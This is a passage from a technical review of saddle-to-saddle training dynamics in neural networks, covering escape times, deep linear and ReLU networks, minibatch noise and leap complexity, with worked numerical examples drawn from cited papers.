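In high dimensions, random weight vectors are almost perpendicular to the hidden direction, so training starts near a saddle even though the weights are not small. With d inputs, the initial overlap m between a neuron and the hidden direction is about 1/√d. For a single neuron and small steps, m grows as dm/dt = 4m, the same exponential growth as near a strict saddle, so leaving the saddle takes a time of about log(d)/8. Training needs on the order of d·log(d) examples.

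Adding neurons does not change this order. At the best step size for each width, the formulas that Arnaboldi and colleagues derive make the number of examples proportional to

1 + 1/p + 4/p² + Δ/2,

where Δ is the variance of the noise in the targets, apart from a small change inside the logarithm. Without noise, this is 6 for one neuron, 2.5 for two, 1.14 for ten and 1 for infinitely many. The largest possible speed-up is therefore sixfold, and ten neurons already provide most of it. With Δ = 10 even infinite width gives less than a twofold speed-up. By comparison, going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies the number of examples by about 2,000 at any width. Arnaboldi and colleagues also found that the randomness of single-example training did little to shorten the wait.

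Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, extended the analysis to targets with several hidden directions and let the lengths of the weight vectors change. The lengths settle quickly, and then the loss stays on a plateau, which they identify as a strict saddle from the Hessian. On this plateau the neurons align with the target independently, so adding more neurons helps little. It helps mainly because one of many neurons is likely to start with an unusually large overlap with the target. With 10,000 inputs, a typical neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.007 and takes five time constants to reach 1, while the best of 100 neurons starts at about 0.027 and takes 3.6.

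## Training that moves from one saddle to the next

After leaving one saddle, a training path can move directly towards another. If it slows down there, leaves, and repeats this several times, the loss falls in steps, with a flat stretch at each saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They have proved the whole sequence for some linear networks with one hidden layer, but for most other networks they have proved only parts of it or none.

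### Learning two modes in turn

In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer that has to reproduce a target matrix. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) restates their solution. The target consists of modes, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength s (a singular value of the matrix). The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the weights start out aligned with the modes and balanced between the two layers.

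Each mode then behaves like the two-weight network with both weights equal to some w, and adds ½(s − w²)² to the loss. Under gradient flow dw/dt = w(s − w²), so the strength learned so far, a = w², obeys

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

From a starting value a₀ the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) · e^(−2st)),

which reaches half of s at t = log(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). For two modes of strength 3 and 1 that both start at 0.001, this happens at t ≈ 1.3 and t ≈ 3.5. Between these times the path passes a rank-one saddle, where the network has learned the strong mode completely and the weights for the weak mode are zero.

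| Time t | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss | Distance to rank-one saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.75 | 2.77 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 3.5 | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 1.4 |

At its closest, the path is 0.27 from the saddle, about a tenth of the straight-line distance between the path's two ends. The loss plateaus only briefly, staying between 0.45 and 0.51 for about 0.3 units of time. If both modes start at 10⁻⁶ instead, the path comes within 0.04 of the saddle and the loss stays in that range for about 2.5 units. Smaller initial weights therefore bring the path closer to the saddle and lengthen the plateau.

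### The first move in deep linear networks

The example assumes weights that are aligned with the target from the start. Jacot and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any number of layers. They keep the width fixed, multiply random Gaussian weights by a factor that shrinks to zero, and follow gradient flow. As the factor shrinks, the path's position at any fixed time converges to the origin. But if time is measured from when the path leaves the neighbourhood of the origin, the path converges to the training path of a network with one neuron in each hidden layer, embedded in the wide network up to a rotation.

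That narrow path ends at a critical point of the one-neuron network. In a wide enough network, the same point is a rank-one saddle, unless its loss is already the lowest possible. Training therefore comes arbitrarily close to a second saddle if it starts close enough to the origin. The theorem requires a single strongest mode. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three weight matrices, and with probability at least ½ for deeper ones. The bound is lower for deeper networks because Jacot and colleagues could not rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

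They conjecture that the path continues through saddles of rank two, three and so on until it reaches a global minimum. Two problems stand in the way of a proof. The first is that training determines the direction in which the path approaches the next saddle, and that direction might be a bad one, whereas at the origin the random initial weights make it possible to rule out bad directions. Adding a little noise would remove this worry. The second is that in deep networks the next saddle has a different shape. The Hessian is zero at the origin, but at the rank-one saddle it is positive along changes to the neuron already in use, and the path has to leave through the remaining flat directions.

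One of their runs looks just as the conjecture predicts. They trained a network with four weight matrices and 100 units in each hidden layer to fit a 10×10 matrix of rank three, starting from weights with a variance of 0.0001. The loss went through three plateaus, which match saddles of rank zero, one and two.

The order of learning also affects which solution training finds. In another experiment, the networks were trained on 20% of the entries of a rank-one 30×30 matrix. With small initial weights, the error on the hidden entries approached zero. In the lazy regime, the networks ended with almost full rank and predicted the hidden entries no better than guessing zero every time.

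### Why the steps can merge

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove the full saddle-to-saddle sequence for linear networks with one hidden layer, and credit earlier work with the mechanism. They assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and a special initialisation in which the output weights are zero and the input weights form perpendicular vectors of length √(2ρ). As ρ shrinks to zero, the network at time c·log(1/ρ) has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c) and none of the weaker ones. Between learning one mode and the next, it sits at a strict saddle. The waits grow like log(1/ρ) while each move takes a roughly constant time, so the moves take up a smaller share of training time as the initial weights shrink.

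The network's directions line up with the target's during the waits, while the loss is still at its initial value. For the two modes of strength 3 and 1, the squared error in the strong mode's direction shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4t), up to a constant.

The new part of the analysis covers networks whose numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. The target then has so many modes that their strengths fill a continuous range. The network still learns the strongest modes first, but it moves on to weaker ones without pausing, so the separate plateaus merge and the loss falls smoothly.

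The steps overlap when modes have similar strengths, unless the modes start extremely small. In the solution for a single mode, a mode of strength 1 takes about 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. For a mode of strength 1.1 to finish rising clearly earlier, say by 2.2 units, both modes have to start below about 10⁻²¹. With strengths of 1.01 and 1, they have to start below about 10⁻¹⁹³, so no practical initial scale separates a hundred modes with strengths evenly spaced between 1 and 2.

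Training can stay near saddles even when the loss curve is smooth. In the limit that Martin and colleagues study, the network has at every moment almost fully learned the modes above the threshold and barely learned the others, which is what a saddle of this loss looks like. Averaged over the modes, the path is therefore always close to some saddle, yet the loss never levels off.

### Minibatch noise

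The results so far are for gradient flow. Corlouer and colleagues asked what minibatch noise changes, using a continuous random process whose noise depends on the weights in the same way as that of stochastic gradient descent. If the weights are aligned and balanced, this process splits into a separate equation for each mode. In a network with D weight matrices and noise-free targets, the variance of the noise in a mode's strength a is proportional to

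(α/b) · (s − a)² · a^(4(D−1)/D),

where α is the step size and b the batch size. The noise vanishes at a = 0, where the gradient of every example is zero, and at a = s, where no error is left. It is largest at a = s/2 for two weight matrices and at a = 0.6s for four. A burst of noise along a mode therefore means that the network is in the middle of learning it.

In a network with six weight matrices and a target with five modes, full and stochastic gradient descent both learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but stochastic gradient descent took longer. Part of the delay has the same cause as the trapping at Type-II saddles, which is that noise slows the typical growth of small weights. For Gaussian inputs and small steps, it lowers their typical growth rate by a fraction of about αs/b, or 3% for α = 0.01, s = 3 and a batch size of b = 1.

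The continuous process predicts the order in which modes are learned better than it predicts the timing. In one comparison it learned all the modes in 30 units of time, while stochastic gradient descent took 200. The assumptions of aligned and balanced weights matter less, since the qualitative predictions also held in runs that did not fully satisfy them.

### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

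Rank is a natural measure of complexity for linear networks but not for others. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, instead count effective units, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. For all three kinds of layer, they prove that each critical point of a narrow network yields critical points of a wider one, through constructions similar to splitting a neuron.

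They also prove that the wider network has invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. For example, two units with identical weights stay identical. Two ReLU units also define an invariant manifold if the weights of one are a positive multiple of the other's. A unit whose weights all start at zero keeps them at zero if its activation is then zero for every input. On such a manifold, a wide network can compute only what a narrower one could.

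Together these facts give a route between saddles. A suitable small push from a saddle with one effective unit puts the weights on a manifold with two effective units. Gradient flow then stays on that manifold, and if it converges, it ends at a critical point of the two-unit network, which is often another saddle of the wide network. The proofs show that such routes exist in deep networks too, but not that training from a random start follows them. Zhang and colleagues study that question only for two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments. They find two mechanisms, both of which need small initial weights in the usual random setting.

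In linear networks, strong modes grow faster than weak ones. Suppose all the weights start at about ε, and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger. When the weights of the strongest mode reach 1, those of the second are at about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.03, that is about 0.1. All the neurons take part in learning each mode.

Units with a quadratic response behave differently, because one unit outgrows the rest. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v². Suppose two units start at 0.01 and 0.009. The larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller one is still at 0.08. If both start ten times smaller, the smaller one is only at 0.009 when the larger one reaches 1. Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, belongs to this class, and in simulations its heads learned one after another.

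The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about width, and the simulations agreed with both. Extra neurons hardly changed the plateaus of a linear network that was already wide enough. Extra heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more random draws. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes in the data equally strong, the linear network kept only its first plateau, while linear attention also kept the later ones, though they were shorter.

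Training can pass near saddles without starting near one. Zhang and colleagues initialised a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put it near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell immediately and only later went through plateaus.

Other networks lack this sequence of saddles even when their initial weights are small. Tanh neurons are almost linear near zero, so the weights of a tanh network first line up along one direction, as in a linear network. But in a tanh network such weights do not form an invariant manifold, so nothing guides the path to the saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

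At the saddles on these paths, the weights of the surplus units were zero, proportional to those of another unit, or linear combinations of other units' weights. These saddles differ from the ones that arise from copying a neuron's incoming weights exactly and splitting its output weight, so a count of exact copies, like the one by Şimşek and colleagues, is a poor guide to the saddles that training encounters.

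### Deep networks with ReLU units

For deep ReLU networks with small initial weights, Bantzis and colleagues analyse the fastest way out of the saddle at the origin. They prove that along this direction the later weight matrices are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the squares of all singular values except the largest make up a share of at most

8c / (√ℓ − c)

of the total, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. No share can exceed 1, so the bound is informative only in layers beyond 81c². The constant c is about 1 if the escape speed is three quarters of its theoretical maximum, and the bound then begins to say something at about the 82nd layer.

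In practice the pattern appears much earlier. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network without bias terms on MNIST and saw two plateaus. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. A second emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct than in a four-layer network, which suggests that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small initial weights to show a clear staircase.

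The early layers can have rank above one in the fastest escape from the origin. For eight points on a circle with alternating labels, a three-layer network whose matrices all have rank one can leave the origin at a speed of at most 0.41. With a first matrix of rank two, it can reach 0.5, and wider networks took this faster route more often. But the theorem does not establish that gradient descent finds the fastest direction, and everything after the first escape is conjecture.

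*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, by Akshay Kumar and Jarvis Haupt, goes a step further for other activations. Kumar and Haupt had already proved that gradient flow from suitable small weights leaves the origin and comes arbitrarily close to another saddle, where some neurons may have all their weights at zero. The proof covers deep networks whose activation is ReLU raised to a power of two or more. The new theorem describes gradient flow that starts a small distance δ from a saddle with such neurons. These neurons' weights stay small for a long time but settle into a fixed direction, which determines how the path leaves the saddle.

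For the p-th power of ReLU, this time is of order 1/δ^(p−1), so when p = 4, starting ten times closer makes it a thousand times longer. The proof requires p to be at least 4, which excludes ordinary ReLU, and the saddle to be a local minimum with respect to the weights of the active neurons. In Kumar and Haupt's experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle at which some neurons were still idle. They could not prove this, and they describe the full sequence in deep networks as an open problem.

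### Features that leave a saddle together

Rawal and DeWeese show that a target with several features does not always produce several steps. Their result covers deep networks with smooth activations and a single output, under the conditions of their escape law, which include small weights in the first layers. Near the origin, such a network is almost linear, so it responds only to the linear part of the target, which for a single output is one direction in the space of inputs.

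When a network is trained on the target 2·tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with independent and identically distributed inputs, its output early in training grows in proportion to 2x₁ + x₂. It learns both features together in a fixed ratio, and a single drop in the loss follows. If the target instead had two outputs, one for each feature, there would be two modes of different strength, and a linear network would learn the stronger one first. The number of outputs can therefore determine whether a network learns its first features together or one after the other.

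This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues remark about linear networks with a single output, which have no sequence of saddles because one neuron is enough to learn any linear target with a single output. After Rawal and DeWeese's networks escape the first saddle, they still have to learn the nonlinear part of the target, which may involve further plateaus.

In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced a measure called leap complexity, which describes when that remaining part comes in steps. To find it, one writes the target as a sum of products of inputs and orders the products so that each adds as few new inputs as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each product adds one new input, while x₁x₂x₃ on its own has leap 3.

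For random inputs with d coordinates, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the computing time of stochastic gradient descent grows like d² if the leap is 1 or 2, and like d to the power of the leap if the leap is larger. With d = 100, the second target would take roughly a hundred times as much computation as the first. They prove a version of this for certain targets and two-layer networks with a modified training procedure, where the path moves from saddle to saddle as the network starts using new coordinates.

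### How close ordinary training comes to this regime

Nearly all of these theorems require initial weights far smaller than usual. In the example with two modes, each weight starts at 0.03 and has to grow more than thirtyfold. Under a standard scheme with variance 1/m, the m weights that connect one input to the hidden layer form a vector of length about 1, whatever the width m. That is already comparable to the final size of the weights in the example, so the weights in a network with one hidden layer would not need to grow much.

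It is less clear whether deeper networks train near saddles. This scheme is the borderline case in the distance theorem of Jacot and colleagues, and in that case their linear networks with four weight matrices approached a saddle early in training. As Zhang and colleagues raised the initial scale, the plateaus gradually shortened and the path stayed further from the saddles. At intermediate scales the plateaus were hard to see, but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. Learning simple patterns first is therefore weak evidence that training came close to a saddle.

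Rawal and DeWeese report that Simon and colleagues (2023) and Atanasov and colleagues (2025) observed stepwise loss curves in practical architectures when they varied the initial scale or the strength of feature learning. The networks included residual networks trained without labels, and convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with labels. These curves fit the theory, but they do not show how close training came to a saddle.

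Large models differ from the theory in other ways too. Their data probably contain many patterns of similar strength, so the steps may merge as they do in wide linear networks. The models also have shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a network might grow more complex by bringing whole layers into use instead of single units, but no theorem covers that case.

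A plateau in a large model could serve as evidence of a saddle if the list of critical points that Zhang and colleagues give were complete. Each plateau would then mean that the network was computing something a narrower network could compute. They know of no other critical points that exist for every data set, but whether there are any is an open question, and particular data sets may add more. A plateau can also come from a gentle slope or from one of the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found.

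The theory makes further predictions that would be harder to explain without a saddle. On the plateau, the network's output should match the best fit of a narrower network, and the plateau should lengthen predictably as the initial weights shrink. Sahasrabudhe's small transformer partly matches the first prediction, since on its plateau it gave the best answer possible without the code. But any model that had not yet learned to use the code would do the same. Repeating the run at several initial weight scales would be a much stronger test and would take little compute.
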